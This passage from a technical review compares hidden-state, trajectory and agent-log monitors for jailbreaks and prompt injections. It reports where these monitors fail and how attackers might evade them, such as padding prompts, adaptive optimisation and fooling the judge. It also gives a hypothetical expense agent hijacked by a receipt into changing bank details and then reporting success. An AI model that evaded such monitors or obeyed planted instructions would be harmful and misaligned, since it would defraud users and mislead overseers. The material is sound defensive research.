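where φₖ is the list of weights for face k, ξₖ is the limit for that face, and f is a processed version of the hidden state. Crossing any one face is enough for an alarm. The processing step is a small trained layer that tends to separate different ideas into different numbers. Training uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", yet some faces specialised. One reacted mostly to bullying and another to kidnapping, which could help a reviewer understand an alarm.

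As a detector, SaP was less accurate than an ordinary small neural network with the same number of parameters. Its accuracy was 91.2 per cent on Llama 2, 90.8 on Ministral and 84.0 on Qwen2, compared with 97.3, 92.9 and 87.6 for the network. SaP did better at steering, which means moving an unsafe hidden state back into the safe region while the model writes. With steering, attack success on Ministral fell from 55.8 to 3.3 per cent, but this drop is little guide to how many attacks SaP would detect.

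Chen and colleagues also tried using SaP only to reject prompts. Ministral's score on a standard general-knowledge exam then fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, presumably because the monitor rejected many harmless exam questions. The other two models' scores were unaffected.

It is still unclear how many faces work best and what shape they should have. SaP's results improved as faces were added, up to about 20 or 30, though many of those faces did nothing. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) needed only two flat boundaries per category of harm after re-expressing the hidden states as sparse features. For categories whose unsafe states all point in similar directions, a cone tended to work better than flat faces.

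### The change caused by a document

The monitors so far look mainly for harmful requests. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built TaskTracker to catch instructions that come from the wrong source, such as "Rank this applicant first" in the applicant's own document. It compares the model's hidden state before and after the model reads outside content:

Δₗ = hₗ(task and document) − hₗ(task)

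As before, hₗ is the last token's hidden state at layer l. An honest document also changes this state, so the size of the change Δ is not enough to identify a new instruction. A linear probe is therefore trained to recognize which changes accompany new instructions, using the score w · Δ + b. To make the signal clearer, Abdelnabi and colleagues end each prompt by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and they read the state before the model writes anything. They later found that this added request may be unnecessary.

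The probe was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, some with an inserted task such as a trivia question. The training data had no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, but the test data had both, along with programming tasks and longer documents. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on all six language models. Because the test data included kinds of inserted task that were absent from training, this is a better test of new attacks than randomly splitting one dataset. However, the attacks were artificial insertions into question-and-answer texts, and the text in real applications may contain legitimate sentences that resemble instructions, such as "please contact my referee by email".

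The probe appears to track how the model treats a sentence, not only its wording. It flagged questions posed as direct instructions more than the same questions occurring naturally in a text. The signal became much weaker when the prompt stated strongly that the document contained instructions the model should ignore. An operator would welcome this if the model did ignore those instructions.

TaskTracker works only if the operator's software distinguishes the trusted task from outside content, as the hiring system does. A job application that raises its score through tuned wording alone may not cause the change of task that the probe detects.

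### SALLIE: one detector for text and images

Azov and colleagues, who work for the software company Intuit, tested a single design on jailbreaks and prompt injections in both text and images. SALLIE stores the hidden states of labelled examples and compares each new input with them. At each layer it finds the k most similar stored examples, using cosine similarity, and calculates the share that are attacks. It averages these shares over a range of layers:

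score = average over the chosen layers of (attacks among the k nearest) / k

The stored set contained about 45,000 harmless examples and 20,000 attacks. A separate validation set of more than 20,000 examples was used to choose k, the layers and the threshold, with at most one false alarm allowed per thousand harmless cases.

The best layers varied widely between models and between text and images. For Gemma-3, which has 34 layers, the detector used the first half for text and the second half for images. For Phi-3.5, which has 32, it used the first 16 for text and layers 8 to 15 for images. For SmolVLM2, which has 24, it used the second half for text and the last six for images.

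In the final test, Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with eight other detectors on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs. RCS-KCD, the one most similar to SALLIE, learns a projection of the hidden states and then measures distances to stored examples. JailGuard alters each input eight times and checks whether the model's answers diverge. GPT-4.1-Mini, a commercial language model, classified each input directly. EEG-Defender and PIShield received only the text that came with each image. The first four columns give the TPR and the last two give the FPR, in per cent.

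| Detector | Text jailbreaks | Text injections | Image jailbreaks | Image injections | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 61 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 11 |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 80 | 75 | 76 | 68 | 6 | 0 |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 70 | 24 | 0 | 41 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 83 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 32 | 9 |
| HiddenDetect | 83 | 30 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
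| EEG-Defender | 18 | 38 | 100 | 91 | 77 | 53 |
| PIShield | 97 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| JailGuard | 88 | 20 | 39 | 56 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 93 | 99 | 67 | 77 | 0 | 0.2 |

On text, GPT-4.1-Mini beat every version of SALLIE on all three measures without access to any hidden states. The text results therefore do not support the argument that hidden states reveal what text conceals. The image results support it more, since SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught every attack, although its false alarm rate was 11 per cent, far above the intended level.

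A simpler choice of settings would have avoided those false alarms. When Azov and colleagues kept the k and layers chosen jointly for Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 and adjusted only the threshold, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught 97.5 per cent of image attacks with no false alarms among 460 harmless images. The full search had produced a threshold of about 0.06, so five or six attacks among 88 retrieved neighbours were enough to trigger an alarm. That threshold worked on the validation images but caused too many false alarms on the test images. The shared settings also worked on images for Gemma-4, which had not been used to choose them, with a TPR of 96 per cent and an FPR of 0.7 per cent. On text for Gemma-4, the TPR was 67 per cent and the FPR was 2.3 per cent.

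A monitor can have a high average detection rate and still miss every attack of one kind. SALLIE on Gemma-3 caught 99 per cent of the image injections from one benchmark but none of the 140 from another, Astra. In the Astra images, the attack text appears in a layout that was absent from the training data.

The comparison puts PIShield and EEG-Defender, two of the older detectors, at a disadvantage. Azov and colleagues fitted both on the validation set, whose text consisted of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and about 98 per cent of the harmless prompts were exam questions. The set contained no text injections, which PIShield is designed to detect. SALLIE's stored examples, by contrast, included 10,000 injections from the same source as the test injections, though from separate subsets. The results for PIShield and EEG-Defender are therefore better evidence about the effect of using too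 narrow a range of harmless examples than about the detectors' designs.

HiddenDetect's results suggest that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss attacks when its threshold allows very few false alarms. Jiang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.85 for LLaVA on images from FigStep, a collection of jailbreaks written as pictures of text. Azov and colleagues later tested the same method on the same model with a threshold set for very few false alarms, and it caught none of the 200 FigStep images. They used the published code, although their description of the method does not match the original.

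They also report F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught. PIShield has an F1 of 0.70 and HiddenDetect 0.47, even though PIShield flagged nearly every harmless input. F1 doesn't count the harmless inputs a monitor correctly passes, and it depends on the share of attacks in the test, so it is a poor guide for an operator who expects attacks to be rare.

### The shared assumption of one fixed space

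These monitors differ less than their names suggest. EEG-Defender's vote at one layer, for instance, is a linear probe in disguise. A hidden state h is closer to the harmful prototype a than to the harmless prototype s when

h · (a/|a| − s/|s|) > 0

which is the probe's formula with the bracket as the weights and a bias of 0. TaskTracker applies a probe to a difference, and SaP combines several probes. HiddenDetect uses a direction that the builder takes from the vocabulary instead of learning it from labelled attacks. SALLIE has no flat boundary, but its stored examples stay where they are.

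Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that most such detectors assume attacks and harmless inputs occupy separate parts of one fixed space, so a boundary drawn between them now will also separate future inputs.

A good reason to start from this assumption is that it allows monitors that need little computation. Once the model has computed its hidden states, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers needs only 4,096 multiplications and some additions. The monitor can finish before the model writes a word. SALLIE takes longer because it searches stored examples. On a 1,000-token text, it took 217 milliseconds with Gemma-3, including 43 for the search, and 712 milliseconds with Phi-3.5, including 420 for the search. JailGuard, which has to generate eight answers, took about 12.9 seconds, though on different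 equipment. SALLIE's stored examples take up 3 to 11 gigabytes, depending on the model.

The other reason is that these monitors perform well on static attacks. TaskTracker's AUROC above 0.99 and EEG-Defender's large reduction in successful jailbreaks are strong evidence that hidden states hold a usable signal. For an operator who already runs the model, a probe adds a second check that needs little extra compute and does not depend on the same compressed embedding as a semantic monitor.

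Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, and for attacks optimised against the detector. Such attacks reduced HiddenDetect's true positive rate to nearly zero. SALLIE's results show that the boundary can also fail without an adaptive attacker. On Gemma-3, a threshold chosen to flag at most one harmless text in 1,000 flagged 36 of 600 harmless texts from new sources.

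## Monitors that follow the internal state across layers and generated words

In a successful jailbreak, the model answers a harmful request as it would answer a harmless one. Between reading the prompt and writing the answer, its internal state should therefore move from a position typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. A monitor that reads only one position can miss this shift if harmless prompts often produce that position too. Trajectory monitors look for unusual paths through these positions, even when each position is common on its own.

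Two of the monitors below track the hidden state of the prompt's last token through the layers, before the model writes anything. A third tracks the hidden states of the answer as the model writes it.

### The shape of ordinary paths

A path is useful evidence only if its shape reflects how the model processes a text. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, tested this on three small language models with 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens. For most prompts, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens at each layer into one list h, then calculated the step from each layer to the next, vₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps. Its curvature is the average angle between one step and the next:

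angle at layer l = arccos( vₗ · vₗ₊₁ / (|vₗ| × |vₗ₊₁|) )

A straight path has an angle of 0. Paths for prompts that required reasoning or analogies had an average angle of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees), compared with 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for minor rewordings. Paths for prompts about related things, such as different animals, moved closer together in the middle and late layers relative to those for other prompts. When an ambiguous word such as "bank" appeared in two contexts with different meanings, its two paths separated.

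These effects disappeared when Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the layers or used an untrained model, so the paths seem to reflect learned processing. But the largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the prompts were attacks. Difficult but harmless questions bend the path too, so a sharp bend is poor evidence of an attack.

### MTK: which reference prompts are nearby

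Zhang and colleagues built Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) to avoid drawing a fixed boundary through the space of hidden states. They assume that the hidden states lie on a curved surface, called a manifold. The monitor records which known prompts are closest to a new prompt at each layer, without calculating the surface itself. It works in three phases.

In the first phase, the builder collects a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, runs them through the model and stores the last token's hidden state at every layer. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, so the bank needs no jailbreaks. The harmless ones include 200 pseudo-malicious prompts, which help keep false alarms on such prompts low.

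The second phase turns a new prompt into a short list of numbers, one per layer. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5, the lowest possible value. If all 800 malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one, the average is 805.5. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the hidden states, which varies between layers and models.

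A small version of the bank has three harmless references (H1, H2 and H3) and three malicious ones (M1, M2 and M3). The model has four layers, and the monitor averages the ranks of the two nearest harmless references. One new prompt asks for forged job references under the guise of a short story, and the other is an ordinary question about writing a cover letter.

| Layer | Disguised request: references, nearest first | Average rank | Ordinary question: references, nearest first | Average rank |
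|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, H1, M2, H2, M3, H3 | 3 | H2, M1, H1, H3, M2, M3 | 2 |
| 2 | M2, M1, M3, H1, H2, H3 | 4.5 | H1, H2, H3, M1, M3, M2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | M1, H2, H1, M2, H3, M3 | 2.5 | H1, H3, M2, H2, M1, M3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | H1, H2, M1, H3, M2, M3 | 1.5 | H2, H1, H3, M1, M2, M3 | 1.5 |

At layer 4, both prompts have an average rank of 1.5, so a monitor that used only this layer could not separate them. The full sequences, (3, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5) and (2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), are easy to separate.

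In the third phase, an isolation forest flags unusual sequences. It is a collection of random decision trees (500 here), trained only on the rank sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree splits the training sequences into two groups at a random cut-off within the range of ranks at a randomly chosen layer. It keeps splitting the groups this way until most sequences are alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual sequence tends to reach the end of a branch after only a few splits. Suppose the harmless training sequences all have average ranks between 1.5 and 2.5 at layer 2. Any cut-off there puts the disguised request, at 4.5, on the high side, and a cut-off near 2.5 leaves few training sequences on that side with it.

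The operator chooses a share of harmless prompts, such as 5 per cent, and sets the threshold at the anomaly score that this share exceeds. A prompt stored in the bank is its own nearest neighbour, so the builder has to exclude its entry when training the forest on that prompt. Otherwise, harmless sequences will look more regular than they are.

An isolation forest ignores the order of the layers, treating them like columns in a spreadsheet. If an engineer reordered them in the same way for training and use, the forest would perform equally well, apart from chance. MTK therefore detects unusual combinations of positions. Its results support reading many layers at once, but do not show that the order of those positions matters.

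### MTK against static attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested ten jailbreak methods on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and released in 2023 or 2024. MTK's mean AUROC over the ten attacks was 0.94 on both Llama models, 0.95 on Mistral and 0.92 on Vicuna. It had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. SelfDefend, the next-best detector overall, uses GPT-3.5 to assess each prompt and averaged about 0.85 on each model.

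The comparison with HSF, the linear probe on the last layer, shows how a learned boundary can fail. Against an attack called SAA, HSF had an AUROC of 0.976 on Vicuna but 0.002 on Llama 3. An AUROC close to zero means that almost every attack scored lower than almost every harmless prompt, so the hidden states did separate the two groups, but the attacks were on the wrong side of the boundary. MTK, which learns only what harmless rank sequences look like, scored 0.835 on Vicuna and 0.938 on Llama 3. HSF was at a disadvantage in this test because Zhang and colleagues gave it only the last token, whereas its designers had used up to eight.

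MTK performed less well at low false positive rates. Against GCG, an automated attack that adds a computed string to a request, it caught 93 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, 74 per cent at 1 per cent and 19 per cent at 0.1 per cent. HiddenDetect, which measures similarity to a refusal, caught 83, 52 and 3 per cent at the same rates.

The results also depend heavily on how the monitor is set up. On three attacks against Llama 2, the average AUROC was 0.838 with 200 reference prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with either of two other standard anomaly detectors lowered the average to 0.878 or 0.814. The main results use the best setting from each comparison. If Zhang and colleagues chose their settings on these same attacks, the main results are probably somewhat too high.

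The choice of harmless references can matter just as much. With malicious prompts from the SafeRLHF collection, the AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. An operator should therefore expect to rebuild and retest the bank with harmless prompts like those its own users send.

Another collection, AdvBench, supplied both the requests behind the test attacks and some of the malicious prompts in the reference bank, so some attacks may have been disguised versions of those prompts. MTK sometimes did just as well with banks that excluded AdvBench, which suggests this overlap is not the main reason for its performance.

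MTK's lead was smaller on models that also take images. Its average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL, compared with 0.928 and 0.878 for HiddenDetect.

### HERALD: the shape of a harmfulness curve

HERALD does use the order of the layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, reduce each layer's hidden state to one harmfulness score and classify the shape of the resulting curve. The score is

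pₗ = cos(hₗ, vₗ)

where hₗ is the last token's hidden state and vₗ is a direction that the builder learns for that layer from labelled harmful and harmless prompts. The method for learning it, linear discriminant analysis, looks for the direction along which the averages of the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

The direction that the monitor uses also seems to affect whether the model refuses. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested this on 200 jailbreak prompts that Llama 3.1 would normally refuse. When they removed the direction from the hidden state at the layer where the curve rises fastest, the refusal rate fell from 94.5 to 61.0 per cent. Removing it at an early or a late layer lowered the rate only to 89 or 88 per cent respectively.

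A small neural network then classifies seven features of the curve:

- the score at the last layer
- the average score over all layers
- the rise from the first layer to the last
- the average size of the bends, where a bend is |pₗ₊₁ − 2pₗ + pₗ₋₁|
- the share of steps that go up
- the onset layer, which is the first layer where the score passes a threshold taken from the training curves
- the score at the onset layer

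Suppose two prompts have the curves (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45) and (0.30, 0.05, 0.20, 0.45). Both have the same score at the last layer, but the first curve rises by 0.40 and goes up at every step, while the second rises by 0.15 and goes down at one of its three steps. The first curve passes an onset threshold of 0.2 at layer 3, and the second passes it at layer 1. The network can use these differences, which the last-layer score doesn't capture.

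Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on eight sets of harmful and harmless prompts. They report macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The table gives this score out of 100, averaged over the eight sets, for different versions of the monitor.

| What the classifier uses | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
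| Score at the last layer | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Score at the best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Raw curve, small network | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| Raw curve, network built for sequences | 85.7 | 85.3 | 88.9 |
| Seven features of the curve | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

A small network scores 0.9 to 1.3 points higher with the seven features than with the raw curve. This modest gain may come partly from a difference in the networks' middle layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt give both networks 288 parameters, but the raw curve has about 32 numbers instead of seven, so its network has room for only about eight units in the middle layer, compared with 32 for the features.

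With the small network, the raw curve did no better than the best single layer, and the network built for sequences beat that layer by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so following the whole path seems to add little by itself. Mohammad and Bayazıt chose the best layer with labelled validation prompts, and an operator could do the same. On OLMo 2, the full monitor's advantage over the best layer ranged from 0.2 points on a set of direct harmful requests to 1.9 points on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks. If most attacks on a system are disguised requests, the extra features may be worth having, especially since the directions for a 32-layer model take up only 262 kilobytes.

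HERALD's jailbreak results call for some caution. With OLMo 2, it scored 98.4 on WildJailbreak and beat all four separate safety models, the best of which scored 96.9. With the other three language models, it scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below the two best safety models. WildJailbreak also shares source material with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to differ as much as possible from that data, HERALD with OLMo 2 scored 95.7 and the best safety model scored 94.8.

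### Two accounts of the same path

Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the path of a jailbreak differently from Zhang and colleagues. In HERALD's curves, harmful prompts start near zero and climb steadily to a high score at the last layer, while harmless ones stay flat or go up and down. In MTK's rank sequences, jailbreaks go up and down and end up close to harmless prompts.

Both descriptions could be correct, because the monitors measure different things. MTK measures distance using all the numbers in a hidden state, and a jailbreak can be close to harmless prompts by that measure. HERALD learns one direction per layer from labelled data that includes disguised requests, so it can find a direction that still separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The same difference may help explain why Zhao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues disagreed about the last layer.

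HERALD's onset layers fit poorly with Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation that a jailbreak hides its purpose, so the model detects that purpose gradually across layers. If the disguise delayed detection, onset should come later for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests, but on Llama 3.1 it came earlier, at layer 7 on average compared with layer 14. The early onset could instead mean that the first layers respond to the unusual wording or length of jailbreaks. In that case, harmless role-play or long fictional prompts might trigger it too.

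HERALD finishes checking the prompt before the model starts to write, so it cannot detect a harmful purpose that emerges only while the model reasons, as Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge. The prompt check still worked on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, with scores 1.1 to 1.7 points lower than on the ordinary version.

### TrajGuard: hidden states during the answer

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the answer as the model writes it. The paper found that at the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often overlap with those of harmless prompts, but they move towards the region of harmful instructions as the answer gets longer. This happened almost immediately on Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2.

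Their explanation is that an attacker can soften a prompt or mix it with harmless material, but a useful harmful answer has to spell out what to do. For example, a story about a clerk who forges job references may look like fiction in the prompt, but the answer looks like instructions by the third step of the forgery.

The monitor uses eight layers where jailbreaks stand out most. At each one, it compares the new token's hidden state with two reference groups, built from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions:

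r = d(harmless group) − d(malicious group)

The distance d is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the spread of each group, so a small deviation counts for more in a direction where the group varies little. A positive r means the state is closer to the malicious group. TrajGuard averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It combines the result x with the previous risk score:

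riskₜ = α × xₜ + (1 − α) × riskₜ₋₁

The monitor raises an alarm when the risk is at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the risk starts at 0. If x takes the values 0, 2, 0, 0, the risk is 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and no alarm is raised. If x is 0, 2, 2, 2, the risk is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and the alarm is raised at the fourth token. The smoothing filters out brief spikes. The monitor checks whether the state has stayed in a suspicious region, but it does not examine the shape of the path as HERALD does.

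After an alarm, the model stops writing, and a language model judges whether the prompt and unfinished answer are safe. In the main tests, the monitored model itself was the judge. If it judges the text unsafe, the answer ends there. Otherwise, the risk score returns to its starting value and the model continues writing.

### What TrajGuard stops, and what it costs

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard against 12 jailbreak methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and report an average defence rate of 95 per cent. This is the share of all attacks that failed with TrajGuard running, including those that would have failed anyway. Average attack success fell from about 65 per cent without a defence to about 5 per cent with TrajGuard, so TrajGuard prevented roughly 92 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded.

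Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, cut average attack success to about 8 per cent while checking only prompts, and it did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral. Safety models can also check answers. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this catches many more jailbreaks, but they left it out of their comparison. Some of TrajGuard's lead may therefore come from having access to the answer rather than from its particular method.

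Monitoring the answer as it is generated helps most against prompts written in a cipher. Llama Guard 3, which checked only the prompts, did not reduce the success rate of these attacks on any of the four models. TrajGuard roughly halved the average rate, from 29 to 14 per cent, and it fell to about 7 per cent when Liu and colleagues used a judge trained on similar attacks. The judge acts only after the hidden states trigger an alarm, so the original judge must have wrongly dismissed many correct alarms.

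For most attack methods, TrajGuard stopped the answer after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, a sentence or two. The method it was slowest to stop took about 86. If the system shows words to the user as it writes them, the user will already have read that much. The delay is a bigger problem for decision systems with short outputs. The hiring model's score from 0 to 100 may take only one or two tokens, but an alarm requires at least three. An agent's tool call could also be complete before the alarm. TrajGuard would suit these systems only if the model wrote out its reasoning first, or if the program held back each action until the check had finished.

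The monitor added an average of 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3. The judge accounts for nearly all of the monitor's added time. In a separate test with answers of up to 128 tokens, the hidden-state checks alone added 0.8 milliseconds per answer, and the full system added 190 milliseconds. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no hidden-state checks, added 750 milliseconds.

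The judge also keeps false alarms down. Without it, TrajGuard raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point with it. Calling the judge at fixed intervals gave the same 1.0-point increase. Liu and colleagues compared these versions on false alarms and delay, but not on how many attacks they stopped. The results support using hidden states to decide when to call a judge more than they support relying on hidden states alone.

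### Access, timing and what the attacker must control

All three monitors need hidden states, but they differ in how much else they require.

| | MTK | HERALD | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states used | Last prompt token, every layer | Last prompt token, every layer | Generated tokens, eight layers |
| Reference data | 1,600 prompts, no jailbreaks | Labelled prompts, including disguised requests | 18,000 instructions, no jailbreaks in the reference groups |
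| Other access | None | None | Ability to pause the answer and call a judge |
| Moment of the alarm | Before the first word | Before the first word | Usually after 18 to 33 tokens |
| What an attacker must control | The prompt's nearest neighbours at many layers | The prompt's scores along one direction per layer | The hidden states throughout the answer, or the judge's verdict |

An early alarm is valuable when the output triggers an action, which favours MTK and HERALD for the hiring system. However, Zhang and colleagues, Mohammad and Bayazıt, and Liu and colleagues tested harmful requests and jailbreaks but not prompt injections. An instruction to rank one applicant first is not harmful in itself, so it may not resemble anything in MTK's malicious bank or score highly on HERALD's harm directions. To catch such instructions, a company would need to build new reference data and retest the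 monitor.

HERALD probably gives an attacker the most freedom. It reduces each hidden state of about 4,096 numbers to a single score, so a prompt could change in many ways without affecting the curve. It is also weaker because it relies on the last token. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts, its F1 on Llama 3.1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5. The F1 of a variant that used only the highest score across layers fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8.

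MTK is harder to imitate because its distances use every number in the hidden state at every layer. Its ranks also change in jumps, so an attacker can't use gradients to lower the anomaly score directly and has to optimise a smooth substitute. TrajGuard monitors hidden states while the model generates its answer, and the attacker can influence those states only through the prompt. To evade it, the attacker would have to keep the states close to the harmless group for most of a harmful answer, or get the judge to approve the answer.

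These are reasons to expect the monitors to resist attack, but only Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor, MTK, against attacks designed to defeat it. MTK still caught most of them. Mohammad and Bayazıt say that an attacker who knows HERALD's directions might be able to reshape the curve, and Liu and colleagues leave attackers with full knowledge of TrajGuard as an open problem.

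## Monitors that follow an agent's steps

Changing an employee's bank details is routine work for an expense agent if the employee asked for it, but fraud if the request came from a line of text in a receipt. To tell the two apart, a monitor needs a record of what the user asked for and what the agent had just read. Most of the monitors below get this record from the log of the agent's steps, so they also work for a company that rents its model and cannot read its hidden states.

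### An expense claim, step by step

Suppose an employee called Dana asks her company's agent to check her claim for a trip in March and approve it if it meets the travel policy. A fraudulent booking site issued her hotel receipt. The agent takes six steps:

1. It opens the claim, which asks for 412 euros for three nights.
2. It looks up the policy, which allows 150 euros a night.
3. It opens the receipt. The amount matches, but the small print says that Dana's bank details have changed and gives a new account number.
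4. It changes the account number on her payment record.
5. It approves the claim.
6. It reports that the claim met the policy.

The claim deserved approval, so a check of the final decision would find nothing wrong. The agent also had permission to use every tool it used. Only step 4 serves the attacker, and this is apparent only from its connection to step 3. A monitor that averages the stated reasoning of 100 runs would barely register that step.

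Similar logs can be harmless. Dana might have included the new account number in her own request. The agent might have read the small print and changed nothing. Or step 3 might have found a genuine finance department warning about fake bank detail changes, which would use many of the same words as the attack.

### DriftNet: a verdict on the run and a label for each step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, built a monitor that reads the log of a whole run. It estimates the probability that the agent acted on an injection and labels each step as benign, injection point (hostile text arrives), hijacked (the action serves that text) or failed injection (hostile text arrives but the agent doesn't follow it). The correct labels for Dana's claim are, in order, benign, benign, injection point, hijacked, benign and benign.

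For each step, the monitor reads the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the details the agent passed to the tool and the result. An unchanged embedding model turns this text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email addresses and web links that the agent passed to the tool, mainly whether they are outside the user's known contacts. These four help to separate steps that may have similar embeddings, such as sending a file to a colleague and sending it to a stranger. They would not help with Dana's claim, because a bank account number is neither an email address nor a link.

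A small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, then combines the steps. It uses later steps as well as earlier ones, which matters because the text at step 3 is an injection point only if the agent later obeys it. Otherwise, it is a failed injection.

The training data came from a collection of 12,536 artificial runs, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe in *AgentDrift* (2026). One language model, Llama 3.3, generated all of them. They cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and each has between 3 and 11 steps. The collection has 4,000 ordinary runs, 5,536 successful attacks and two sets of 1,500 hard cases. In the first set, the agent meets a real injection and refuses to follow it. The second set contains legitimate content that looks suspicious, and even the language model that screened the data made errors on it.

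Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs whose task templates did not appear in training. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on six features, including a count of suspicious keywords. The table gives the percentage of runs that DriftNet and the classifier each flagged.

| Type of run | Number | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent serves until the end | 450 | 90.2 | 99.8 |
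| Attack that the agent serves for one or two steps | 208 | 11.1 | 98.6 |
| Attack that the agent acts on only after a delay | 117 | 17.1 | 93.2 |
| Injection that the agent refused | 218 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless run with suspicious-looking content | 204 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary run | 525 | 9.0 | 1.5 |

Dana's claim belongs in the second row, where the simple classifier missed almost nine in ten attacks. DriftNet also identified the exact injection point in 98.7 per cent of attacked runs, so an operator can see which source to distrust and where to start undoing the damage.

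Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 errors, which were 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms. In 11 of the missed attacks, the hijacked actions were internal, such as freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, so the four contact features gave no signal. In nine of the 12, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests faulty data. Adjusting the threshold would fix few of the errors, because 11 of the missed attacks had probabilities below 0.12 and 12 of the false alarms had probabilities above 0.99.

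The results may depend heavily on the artificial data. Each run takes place in an invented world with its own names and companies, and some worlds contain mostly attacks. Guessing each run's type from its world alone is right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for always guessing "not attacked". DriftNet's embeddings include the names from these worlds. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reply that the worlds cannot explain the step labels, because every step in a run shares the same world. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out other regularities in the data. DriftNet labelled all 218 refused injections correctly, perhaps partly because a single model tends to write refusals in a recognisable way. Pinjari and Saint-Germain make no claim about logs from real agents.

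### Runs that share a harmless beginning

DriftNet has to learn from labelled attacks. RGE, a monitor by He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, instead asks after each step whether the run still matches the task that the user authorised. Its name stands for role, goal and evidence:

- Role: does the agent stay within the scope it was given? Opening other employees' claims would fail this test.
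- Goal: is it still working on the assigned task? Changing Dana's payment record would fail.
- Evidence: do its decisions rest on the task, the user's information and what it has observed? Approving a claim because of a policy exception that appears nowhere would fail.

The test runs came from 80 tasks in desktop computing, financial analysis and clinical records. He and colleagues created 80 harmless runs and 81 "prefix-paired" runs, each of which starts with the same steps as a harmless run and then drifts from it at a marked step. A monitor cannot tell the two runs in a pair apart by recognising the task or the opening steps, and the evaluator knows when the drift began.

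Before a run, a language model lists what the task requires. After each step, it fills in a structured form about the agent's action, such as whether it widened the scope or which requirement it met. Fixed formulas then turn the form into deviations r, g and e for role, goal and evidence, each between 0 and 1. The monitor combines them as

u = αᵣr + α₉g + αₑe + 0.25φ

where the three α weights add up to 1. The term φ is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.4, so it adds weight when everything is moderately wrong at once. A running total keeps track of earlier steps:

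sₜ = γ × sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The monitor raises an alarm when either u at a single step or the total, s, exceeds its threshold. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the thresholds are 0.6 for u and 0.8 for s. If u is 0.3 at each of four steps, it stays below its threshold, but s rises from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89, which triggers an alarm at the fourth step.

He et al. also tested nine measures that score each step separately, using attacks that relied only on legitimate tools. The best measure reached an AUROC of 0.73. When a language model scored the same runs for role, goal and evidence, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99. This supports comparing a run with its task, though the model scored the runs after they were completed.

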